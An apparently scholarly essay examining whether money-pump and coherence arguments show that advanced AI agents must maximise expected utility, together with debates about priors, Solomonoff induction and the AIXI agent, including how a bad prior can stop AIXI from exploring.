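In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems cited for the first premise proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey contain nothing about dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book theorems concern credences and put no limits on preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

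Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose A is a job as a lawyer, A+ is the same job with an extra $1,000 a year, and B is a job as a musician. Someone who is indifferent between A and B will prefer A+ to B, since any bonus breaks a tie. But a person can prefer A+ to A and have no preference between B and either of them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, but an agent that must choose something can still have them, because it can choose arbitrarily.

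The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. The agent starts with A+. It may trade A+ for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then trade B for A, since it doesn't prefer B to A. It ends with A when it could have kept A+.

Thornley points out that the agent need not make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has turned down. After trading A+ for B, it refuses to trade B for A, which goes against none of its preferences because it has no preference between A and B. The policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. Suppose it has turned down A+ and must now choose between A and a third job, C. The policy rules out A, which is a problem only if the agent prefers A to C. But then it also prefers A+ to C, so both remaining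 jobs are worse than A+, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A+. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

The policy makes the agent's choices depend on options that are no longer available. A musician who once turned down A+ has to refuse A, while one who was never offered A+ may accept it. A defender of the pump as an argument about rationality can object that lost opportunities shouldn't matter. That objection gives less support to a prediction about capable machines, which could easily keep a record of what they have turned down. Gustafsson also offers pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, but all three assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps may escape them too.

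### Planning with incomplete preferences

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns Thornley's policy into a formal rule and proves several theorems about it. Petersen distinguishes pumps in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose from pumps in which they only permit it to. An agent is invulnerable if it avoids both kinds. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans and discards any that it likes less than another. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not worse than another at an earlier stage.

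Agents that follow the rule are invulnerable when they know the results of their choices. They are also invulnerable under uncertainty if they predict their own later choices by reasoning backwards. Instead of transitivity, the proofs require only a weaker condition that rules out cycles containing a strict preference.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because the agent could do better by committing to more complete ones. Suppose an agent prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as much of every fruit and more of at least one. A coin toss will decide whether it can swap 1 apple for 3 oranges or 1 orange for 3 apples. If the agent keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference, it will refuse either swap. If it committed in advance to accept whichever swap it was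 offered, it would gain an average of 1 apple and 1 orange.

Petersen's agent can make this gain without changing its preferences, because it compares plans before the coin lands and rejects the plan of refusing both swaps. But it then trades as an agent that valued apples and oranges equally would. Petersen argues that following one plan does not make the agent's preferences complete, and compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Wentworth objected that the agent still behaves as if its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. Petersen answered that the agent might choose differently if offered the same options again. If options appear that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices may determine some of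 its later ones, but Petersen proves that they always leave it free to choose between some options.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In an online exchange with Thornley, Yudkowsky offered to use money pumps to prove the two missing assumptions, completeness and transitivity. An agent with cyclic preferences pays a penny for each trade around the cycle, and he took this to show that preferences must be transitive. If an agent had no preference between two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction completed a cycle, since the agent would have no reason to object. He would then use Wald's theorem to complete the argument.

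Thornley answered that the first pump establishes only that preferences must be acyclic, meaning that they contain no cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C has acyclic preferences, yet it violates transitivity because it doesn't prefer A to C. Another participant tried to pump this agent by offering it A or C. If it chose C, it would pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up with A but two pennies poorer. Thornley replied that an agent that knows the offers will choose A at the start, because it will see that choosing C means paying two pennies for A. In the second pump, the agent does have a reason to object to some swaps, because its policy forbids them.

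Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that is not dominated but that we can't describe as maximising expected utility. A rock isn't dominated either, he said, because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. The agent with the job offers can't be described that way. When offered A+ or B, it sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B, and its choices between A and B vary in the same way. An expected utility maximiser would do this only if A+, A and B all had the same utility, but the agent always chooses A+ over A. Within any one series of offers, however, its choices can look exactly like a maximiser's.

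The two sides therefore disagree about how much such an agent matters. Thornley concedes that an agent with a single gap is almost an expected utility maximiser, but an agent can have many gaps. He also accepts that developers who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it, may well end up with something close to a maximiser. He rejects the claim that an agent built with incomplete preferences will become a maximiser because it would otherwise be exploited. Neither money pumps nor Wald's theorem establishes that claim, which would need evidence about how training and self-modification change preferences.

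There is also disagreement about what counts as dominated. Suppose a coin toss puts a contract for job A in one of two envelopes and a contract for job B in the other, and the employer adds $1,000 a year to the contract in the right-hand envelope. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two contracts. But the right-hand envelope gives a 50% chance of each job with the bonus, and the left-hand one gives the same chances without it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the right-hand envelope. On the rival view, the agent may lack a preference between the envelopes, because whichever one it takes, it will not prefer the contract in the other.

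### Bales's objections

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the argument as it stands but thinks it points towards better ones. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the completeness pump succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour. He thinks the first premise fails instead because an agent can violate continuity without being exploitable. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether that risk is 10% or 0.001%. This may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because the penny always reduces the risk. Bales suggests either using a theory that doesn't require continuity or openly assuming continuity as a simplification.

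He also doubts that capable agents will avoid every dominated strategy. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are cyclic, like the pizza buyer's. Such cycles do an agent little harm unless someone knows about them and can offer the right trades, and a swindler can use lies or threats instead. Removing every inconsistency may take more computation than any machine has, and the effort might be better spent on understanding the stock market.

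An AI that can redesign itself would not necessarily remove a cycle in its preferences either. If the pizza buyer reversed its preference for mushroom over onion, the new version would pay to exchange mushroom for onion, which the old version considers a change for the worse. Bales therefore proposes the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems towards approximately maximising expected utility, mostly in situations they often meet or where someone could easily exploit them.

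### Utilities over whole histories

Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might not help us predict how an AI will behave. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utilities can depend on everything that happens over time. As with the man on a diet in the previous section, one can always assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The pizza buyer may want mushroom, pineapple, onion and mushroom pizza in that order, and be happy to pay $3 for it. Bales accepts the point and concludes that calling an agent an expected utility maximiser rules out no behaviour unless we also restrict its utility function.

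The same freedom undermines money-pump arguments. To show that the pizza buyer has lost anything, we have to assume that it cares only about which pizza and how much money it ends up with. Yudkowsky makes similar assumptions in his examples, for instance that the hospital administrator wants only to save lives. The theorems are informative when we already know roughly what an agent wants. To predict that an AI will seek resources, we might assume that it values every chess win equally, whenever and wherever it happens, and always wants more. Any evidence for that assumption would have to come from the AI's design and training.

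### Agents that endorse their own decision rule

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* derives expected utility without using money pumps or assuming completeness. In its setup, a leader must choose a successor before knowing which situation the successor will face. Sometimes a candidate would, in every situation, give each outcome the same chance as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever such a candidate is available, it picks one or does something that leads to the same overall chances. The leader is a consequentialist if its behaviour depends only on the list of lotteries available to it, so a leader that always picks the first lottery on the list is a consequentialist. The theorem is that a consequentialist is reflectively stable exactly when it maximises expected utility.

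The people who violated independence fail this test. Suppose the successor has a 25% chance of facing a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and otherwise gets nothing. A successor with the leader's own preferences would take the sure 3,000, so appointing one gives a 25% chance of 3,000. Appointing a successor who would gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000. The leader prefers the second lottery, so it appoints a successor who would choose differently than it would. Nobody loses money in this example, but the leader doesn't endorse its own way of choosing.

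The proof treats lotteries as points in space. In each situation, the lotteries the leader rejects lie in certain directions from the one it chooses. If a rejected lottery lay in one direction in one situation and in the opposite direction in another, one could construct two succession problems with identical lists of lotteries in which stability required different choices. A consequentialist can't respond differently to identical lists, so a flat surface must separate the rejected directions from their opposites. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives the utilities. A second utility function breaks any ties left by the first, and so on. The theorem therefore does not establish continuity.

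This theorem does not apply to Thornley's agent either. The agent may refuse A because it once turned down A+, so its behaviour depends on more than the available lotteries, which means it is not a consequentialist in the required sense. The definition also excludes someone who dances for the pleasure of moving, whatever the dancing leads to. Counting the dancing as part of the outcome does not solve this, because the proof requires that every action could lead to every outcome, and staying still can't lead to having danced. Reflective stability is also a strong condition, since it covers every conceivable choice of successor, and few agents ever appoint one. The essay suggests that choosing a plan may resemble choosing a successor, but it offers this only as a hope.

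An agent can also approve of its own decision rule without insisting on it. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. It would accept building another satisficer, but it might build a maximiser instead, because that would also be good enough.

Maximising expected utility does not guarantee self-endorsement either, if the outcome depends on predictions of the agent's behaviour. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent disposed to pay expects to gain $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying can then only cost it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore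 want to change its own decision rule. The theorem about successors excludes such cases by assuming that the situations a successor faces don't depend on who the successor is.

Demski and colleagues study agents that instead choose the policy with the highest expected utility by the credences they held before any observations. They prove that these agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves if their rewards depend on what they do and not on how they reason. They describe their proofs as sketches and find this one unsatisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation never has to trust a later decision. Their proof for agents that decide one step at a time also has to assume that the agent's decisions are already well coordinated.

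## Can a theorem pick out the right prior?

An agent can obey every rule so far and still expect rain in the desert every day, because the rules leave its prior open. Data alone can't replace a prior, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows with a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict its value at 0. Most people would guess 0, but 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and every possible value at 0 is equally common among them.

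An agent that starts with the same credence in every function therefore has a credence of 1/19 in each value at 0, both before and after the observations. To do better, it must favour some functions from the start. Statisticians often recommend choosing from a small class of functions, since a large class can fit almost any data. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that returns to 0 after 18, belongs to a class just as small as the class of straight lines. It fits the observations as well as x does, because the product is zero at all three observed points, yet its value at 0 is 9 rather than 0.

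| Functions that get equal credence at the start | Number in the class | Number that fit the observations | Credence that the value at 0 is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19¹⁹ | 19¹⁶ | 1/19 |
| Cubics and anything simpler | 130,321 | 19 | 1/19 |
| Straight lines | 361 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ − 4x² plus any straight line | 361 | 1 | 0 |

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. They show that no learning method beats chance on average over all possible functions, so a learner that does better than chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others.

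Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty. Suppose we have solved a hundred such problems and the answer was always a straight line. We can treat the series as one function from the number of a problem to its solution. The same count then shows that every solution to the next problem is equally common among the ways the series could continue. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution by imagining creatures that each compute one fixed function and die if they get the day's input wrong. If every function is equally common in the first generation, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

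### Uniqueness and permissivism

An agent needs some prior, but there might still be only one right choice. Philosophers call this idea the uniqueness thesis, which says that a given body of evidence warrants exactly one set of credences. Permissivism denies this, holding that two people with the same evidence can have different credences and both be rational. Both sides agree that people with different evidence should often have different credences.

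Statisticians have a similar dispute. Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, describe it as one between objectivists, who think reason alone determines the probability of one proposition given another, and subjectivists, who think it often does not. They side with the objectivists but believe most Bayesians are subjectivists.

Suppose two jurors hear the same testimony, and one has a credence of 0.9 in the defendant's guilt while the other has 0.3. A supporter of uniqueness can object that if the first juror admits 0.3 is just as reasonable, her vote to convict seems to depend on something other than the evidence. A permissivist can answer that the juror has to weigh testimony by some standard, and that 0.9 is not arbitrary by hers. The permissivist can also ask for the rule that gives the one correct credence, which a theorem that singled out one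 prior would supply.

### Indifference

The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it two centuries ago, and Fiorillo and colleagues defend it as a universal rule. They divide the possibilities into indivisible units, give every unit the same weight, and count the units in each outcome. If the units are the 52 cards in a pack, the probability that the next card is an ace is 4/52, a face card 12/52, and a number from 2 to 10 36/52. But someone who treated these three groups as the units would give each a probability of 1/3.

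The defenders accept this. They say that if a model distinguishes only between the sun rising tomorrow and the sun not rising, each gets a probability of 1/2, and that the fault is in the choice of model. Anyone who objects that a unit can be divided just prefers another model. The rule therefore gives one answer per model, and two people who disagree about probabilities will disagree about models instead. In the example of the 19 points, the choice of model determines whether one learns nothing or becomes certain.

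The problem also arises for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a driver covers 60 kilometres in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. If all times are equally likely, the probability that she takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But that means driving faster than 40 kilometres an hour, which has probability 2/3 if all speeds are equally likely. Fiorillo and colleagues think one can resolve such conflicts by deducing the possibilities from an explicit model of what exists. Here the model would have to specify how the driver chooses her speed, which we don't know.

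It is also difficult to assign the same probability to each of infinitely many possibilities. No ordinary number works, since infinitely many zeros add up to 0 and infinitely many copies of any positive number add up to infinity. Fiorillo and colleagues instead use infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, so that infinitely many of them can add up to 1. However, one still has to choose the units.

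### Maximum entropy

Indifference also gives no guidance when evidence favours some cases without fixing their probabilities. Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4 in the long run, whereas a fair die's would average 3.5. In 1957 Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all cases, which is the logarithmic penalty that a forecaster with those probabilities expects. It is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the rule keeps them as close to equal as the evidence allows. For the die, it makes each face about 1.19 times as probable as the face numbered one lower.

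Other rules also keep the probabilities close to equal. One is to choose the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which makes the probabilities rise in equal steps of 1/35.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.247 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.095 | 0.124 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.210 | 0.238 |

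In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson published a proof that only maximum entropy meets certain consistency requirements. One is that the answer must not depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem. Another, system independence, is that when we have separate information about separate systems, we must get the same answer whether we treat the systems one at a time or together. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská proved a similar theorem from different axioms in 1990. Both results cover only finite sets of cases, according to *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026).

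System independence is the disputed axiom. Suppose we know that two dice each average 4, but nothing about how they are related. Maximum entropy treats the dice as independent and gives a double six a probability of 0.247 × 0.247 = 0.061. The rule of squares gives a double six 0.057 if we apply it to each die separately and multiply, but 0.052 if we apply it to all 36 combinations at once. In the second calculation, a six on one die lowers the probability of a six on the other from 0.238 to 0.217, so the rule seems to introduce a connection between the dice that was not in the information we started with.

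The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that the axiom requires more than consistency. If we know that the dice are independent, we should multiply their probabilities. The rule of squares then gives the same result, because the sum of squares over the 36 combinations is the product of the sums for the two dice, and we minimise it by minimising each. But knowing two averages does not tell us that the dice are independent. If the axiom applies only to systems that we know to be independent, the requirements are met by a family of rules that maximise quantities called Rényi entropies, including both rules in the table. Trésor and colleagues accept that the original proof does not single out maximum entropy, and report that physicists were still arguing about the axioms in 2015.

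Trésor and colleagues close the gap by adding a different axiom, which they illustrate by inferring how many people are in each room of a building. Suppose each room has its own rent per person. We learn something about how one floor's rent divides between its rooms and, separately, something about the floor's total rent. If we later revise the total, the inferred division should not change. They require this for every possible set of rents. The only rule that satisfies this axiom and their others is to choose the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution. This divergence is the average of log₂(p/q) under the new probabilities, where p is the new probability of a case and q is its reference probability.

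The reference distribution serves as a prior. If it is uniform, the rule is maximum entropy. Trésor and colleagues make it uniform by requiring that relabelling the cases not affect the answer. This requirement brings back the principle of indifference, so the result again depends on how the cases are listed. Without the requirement, the theorem determines how to adjust a prior to new constraints, but not which prior to start with.

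### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program can produce, rather than a list of cases made for one problem. We write our observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s. We imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, and choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output starts with that sequence. A particular program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), so short programs count for more. Many people see this as a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

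Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by taking the probability of the sequence so far followed by a 1, and dividing it by the probability of the sequence so far. The idealised agent AIXI uses this method to make predictions. Some programs stop printing, so the credences that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 may add up to slightly less than 1. No program can carry out the method exactly, because doing so would require knowing which programs will go on printing.

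The main argument for Solomonoff induction is an optimality result like the one about the eight rain forecasters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves it for any weighted average of predictors. The random program amounts to such an average, with a weight of 2^(−L) for a predictor whose description has L bits. The descriptions must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Let M(x) be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the data x, and let ν(x) be the probability that some computable predictor gives to them. The average includes the term 2^(−L) × ν(x), and no other term is negative, so

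M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) × ν(x)

Taking logarithms turns this into a comparison of total logarithmic losses:

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + L

The total regret against the rival is therefore at most L bits, however long the data. For a rival with a 1,000-bit description, the average regret over a million observations is at most 0.001 bits per observation. The proof makes no assumption about the data, which could even come from an opponent trying to mislead the predictor.

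The result depends on the logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a predictor that must guess 0 or 1 and loses a point for each mistake. An opponent who knows the method can make every guess wrong, even though one of two very short programs, "always guess 0" or "always guess 1", would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the opponent's sequence does not look like one that would arise naturally, since producing it requires knowing the predictor's guesses, which are incomputable.

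### The choice of reference machine

The length of a description depends on the computer that reads it, called the reference machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter. If the interpreter takes c bits, a program of L bits on one machine needs at most L + c bits on the other. This is the invariance theorem, and it implies that the bound on regret rises by at most c.

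Even a tiny change in the bound can come with a large change in predictions. Let 1 stand for a black raven and 0 for a white one, and suppose that on machine U a 10-bit program prints 1s forever. We can design a machine V on which a program that starts with 1 does whatever the rest of the program would do on U, and a program that starts with 0 prints twenty 1s followed by 0s forever. V is universal too, and every program for U needs only one more bit on V.

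After twenty black ravens, the program for "always black" has a weight of 1/2,048 on V, while the program that now switches to white has a weight of 1/2. On these two programs alone, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next raven is white. If it is black, the switching program is ruled out, and V's predictions match U's from then on. The theorem's bound on regret against "always black" is 10 bits for U and 11 for V, so it hardly distinguishes the two machines, although they make opposite predictions about the twenty-first raven.

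The switch could just as well come after a million ravens. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Jan Leike and Hutter that Solomonoff's prior can assign any distribution to sequences of a fixed length, depending on the machine. Sterkenburg explains that the invariance theorem is weaker than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the difference between their description lengths becomes negligible per observation as data accumulate, but for any fixed data, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. Both papers also point out that every prior favours sequences that are short in some language. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore excludes no prior until someone chooses the language.

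### Merging of opinions

Subjectivists often answer that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 supports them. If Ann gives positive probability to every event that Bob does, Bob is certain that her predictions will converge to his as they both see more data. If the condition also holds in the other direction, Ann is certain that Bob's predictions will converge to hers. Theorists call this convergence "merging of opinions".

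Suppose Bob starts with equal credence in every proportion of black ravens, while Ann starts with the credences Bob would have after seeing 1,000 white ravens. After both see n black ravens and no white ones, Bob's credence that the next will be black is (n + 1)/(n + 2) and Ann's is (n + 1)/(n + 1,002). After nine ravens, these are 0.91 and 0.01. After 1,000, they are 0.999 and 0.5, and after 100,000, both exceed 0.99.

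The theorem puts no limit on how many observations merging takes. Ann could have started as if she had seen a billion white ravens, and the condition would still hold. After any number of observations, some priors that will eventually merge still disagree about the next one, so anyone who has to decide today is relying on a prior. Merging fails if one person rules out something the other allows. For example, someone who treats the ravens as unconnected, as Van Horn's counting rule does when the premise doesn't link them, keeps a credence of 1/2 however many ravens they see.

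The theorem shows only that the agents themselves are certain they will come to agree. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of Solomonoff induction, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. He also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Supporters answer the objection that Solomonoff induction is incomputable by proposing computable approximations, and the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by appealing to convergence. But the approximations need not converge to one another, so supporters cannot rely on both answers at once.

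### Putnam's diagonal argument

We call a predictor universal if it eventually predicts correctly every sequence that some program can generate. In 1963 Hilary Putnam used an argument against Carnap that shows no computable predictor is universal. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's credences in 0 and 1 at each step and adding whichever bit has the lower credence (or 0, if they tie). The predictor's credence in the correct bit is never above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step and it never learns the pattern. But because the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and a program that generates the sequence predicts it without any loss. The predictor's regret relative to that program therefore grows without limit.

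Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin seem to have avoided this problem by requiring less than computability. Their prior, M, can be approximated from below. One runs all programs in parallel and adds the weight of each program once its output is found to start with x. The estimate never decreases and never exceeds M(x), but one can't tell how far below M(x) it still is. The class of all priors that can be approximated from below includes M, and M does nearly as well as every member. M is therefore universal for its own class, which Putnam's argument had ruled out for computable predictors.

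Sterkenburg argues that this escape fails because a prediction is a ratio of two prior probabilities. The estimates of both keep rising, so their ratio can move up or down, and a long calculation may give a worse answer than a short one. He also proves that no other procedure could approximate the predictions from below. Suppose one could. We start a sequence with 1s and continue until the procedure establishes a credence above 1/2 that the next bit is 1. This must happen eventually, because a universal predictor learns the pattern "all 1s". We then add a 0, return to adding 1s, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often, so it is not universal.

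One could relax the requirement again to admit every predictor whose estimates eventually converge, even if they fluctuate first. Putnam's argument then applies to this larger class, so no predictor in it can match all the others. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who uses Solomonoff induction must at some point stop calculating and announce a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and therefore not universal, but if no program could make that decision, the method can't be carried out in practice.

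### Prediction relative to background information

Ebtekar and colleagues accept Putnam's result and agree that any computable predictor can have unlimited regret against a rival that works out its predictions and confidently predicts the opposite. But they think a predictor only needs to compete with methods that people could actually use, and they measure how accessible a method is by how briefly one can point to it. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a one-line command.

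They therefore give the universal computer background information, q, such as a snapshot of the whole internet, and apply Solomonoff's prior to programs that can read q. Any published predictor then has a short description, however long its code is. A program in any existing programming language also has a short description, because q contains the language's interpreter.

Their main theorem compares this relativised predictor with any rival whose code is p. It states that the regret on data x is at most the information that p contains about x, plus a constant. They define this information as the number of bits that access to p saves in describing x for someone who already has q. The proof is short:

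- A Solomonoff predictor with access to p can run the rival, so its loss is at most a constant more than the rival's.
- Giving it access to q as well raises its loss by at most another constant.
- The difference between having p and q and having only q is, by definition, the information that p contains about x.

Suppose a rival's code includes the results of next season's 1,000 football matches, each recorded as a home win or not. If nobody could have foreseen them, the rival might beat the relativised predictor by about 1,000 bits, and according to the theorem this advantage comes from the results in its code. Now suppose the code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to the data. The original bound would allow a regret of millions of bits because the code is so long, but the new bound stays small.

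A further theorem shows that a short program can't create much of this information. If a program of r bits generates predictors using q and any number of coin tosses, those predictors contain on average at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what q supplies. Engineers therefore can't expect to invent a predictor that does much better without new information. To apply the theorem to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes, including human thought, are computable.

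The approach also gives a reason to guess 0 in the 19-point example. We can easily write a program that settles on the function x after seeing only that the value at 4 is 4. To make a program settle on the cubic at that stage, we would have to put information equivalent to the other observations into its code.

### The use of an incomputable ideal

The two papers' theorems do not conflict. Sterkenburg's theorems are about what a predictor must be like to count as universal, and those of Ebtekar and colleagues are about a predictor that nobody can run. Neither Sterkenburg nor Ebtekar and colleagues claim that Solomonoff induction is sure to predict well. Ebtekar and colleagues reject the argument that simplicity must be a good guide because simple models have worked on real data. They object that it relies on past success to justify a way of learning from the past. Sterkenburg doubts the role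 of simplicity for a different reason. In his view, Solomonoff's predictor is universal because its average gives some weight to every predictor in its class, and it is not clear what a preference for simplicity adds to that explanation.

The main disagreement is whether an incomputable ideal can guide people who build learning systems. Ebtekar and colleagues use it as an upper bound on performance. For example, image classifiers sometimes identify water birds by the water in the background and fail when a bird is on land. If the relativised predictor would make the same mistake from the same data, a better algorithm won't help, and the developers need to supply more information. If it would avoid the mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm may exist.

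Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal has almost no content, because any computable method is an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of reference machine and time limit. Every approximation also loses universality, the property that made the ideal attractive. He concludes that the advice amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and that developers would do better to study the assumptions behind their methods and the data for which those assumptions are appropriate. His objection is a problem for the test with the water birds, because developers can only estimate what the ideal predictor would do through some approximation. It does not weaken the theorem about rivals, which limits what any method can achieve without extra information.

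They disagree in the same way about neural networks. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues reported that random settings of a network's parameters tend to produce simple functions, as measured by how much a standard compression algorithm can shorten them. Ebtekar and colleagues consider this one sign that modern systems may share the bias of universal induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks it shows one particular bias, tied to one kind of compression, and provides no evidence of a link to a universal prior.

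Background information does not settle the choice of machine either. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the choice matters little if everyone agrees on a simple reference machine, perhaps one suggested by physics, and puts everything else they know into q. But someone who uses machine V with the same q has a guarantee only one bit weaker than someone who uses U, and can still expect the twenty-first raven to be white. So without agreement on a machine, two people can have the same background information and observations, have almost equally strong guarantees, and make opposite predictions. A permissivist can accept everything Ebtekar and colleagues prove, and a supporter of uniqueness still needs an argument for one machine over the other.

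## Is there a provably best design for an agent?

Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with expected utility to define AIXI, an agent that also acts. At each step AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with some credence in every environment that a program can simulate, and more credence in those with shorter programs. It then acts so as to maximise its expected total reward, with early rewards counting for more than late ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it in a way that fits into one formula:

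AIXI = the policy π with the highest value of Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all the environments ν. The weight w(ν) is AIXI's initial credence in ν, and V(π, ν) is π's expected reward in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent needs no separate rule for learning, because a policy already specifies what to do after any observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards with a utility function over whole histories. A best policy still exists if that function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future have little effect on utility.

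In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same sum as a measure of any agent's intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no program can compute either AIXI or the score. It adds that known algorithms could in principle score higher with more computing power, though for steady gains, brute-force versions would need computing power to grow very rapidly.

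### The rewards of untried actions

A rain forecaster sees the next day's weather whatever they predicted, so we can compare all forecasters on the same data. The previous section's bound on the regret of Solomonoff induction relies on this. But an agent's data depend on what it does. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.3, and the right lever always gives 0.9. An agent that only pulls the left lever will learn to predict the 0.3 perfectly, but it will never see the right lever's reward.

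Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth while it follows that policy. The proof does not cover actions that AIXI doesn't take. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers also conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, but this was false. AIXI explores exactly as much as its credences make worthwhile. Since later rewards count for less, it has to start early to use what it knows, when most of its credences still come from its prior.

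### A prior that expects disaster

Leike and Hutter show how badly this can go. In the lever example, suppose we give AIXI a prior with two parts. The first is an ordinary universal prior. The second makes the same predictions as long as the agent pulls left, but predicts that after one pull of the right lever all rewards will be zero forever. The second part has ten times the weight of the first.

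| Part of the prior | Weight | Expected reward for always pulling left | Expected reward after pulling right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/11 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| Disaster | 10/11 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.3 | at most 0.09 |

AIXI therefore pulls the left lever. It keeps doing so because both parts make the same predictions about that lever, so nothing it observes changes their weights. It would try the right lever only if it expected less than about 0.09 from the left one. The disaster it is avoiding would never have happened, so it loses 0.6 at every step, forever.

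The combined prior is still universal because it gives some weight to every environment that the ordinary prior does. If it were used only for prediction, its total regret relative to the ordinary prior would be at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The reward that an agent can lose has no such limit. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no equivalent of the invariance theorem, which limits how much a predictor can lose from a change of reference machine.

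Their construction works for any computable policy whose expected reward stays above some small threshold. For example, if the reward is 1 for each correct guess of the next bit and the favoured policy gets every third bit right, AIXI may get only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward would avoid this problem, because the threat concerns later rewards.

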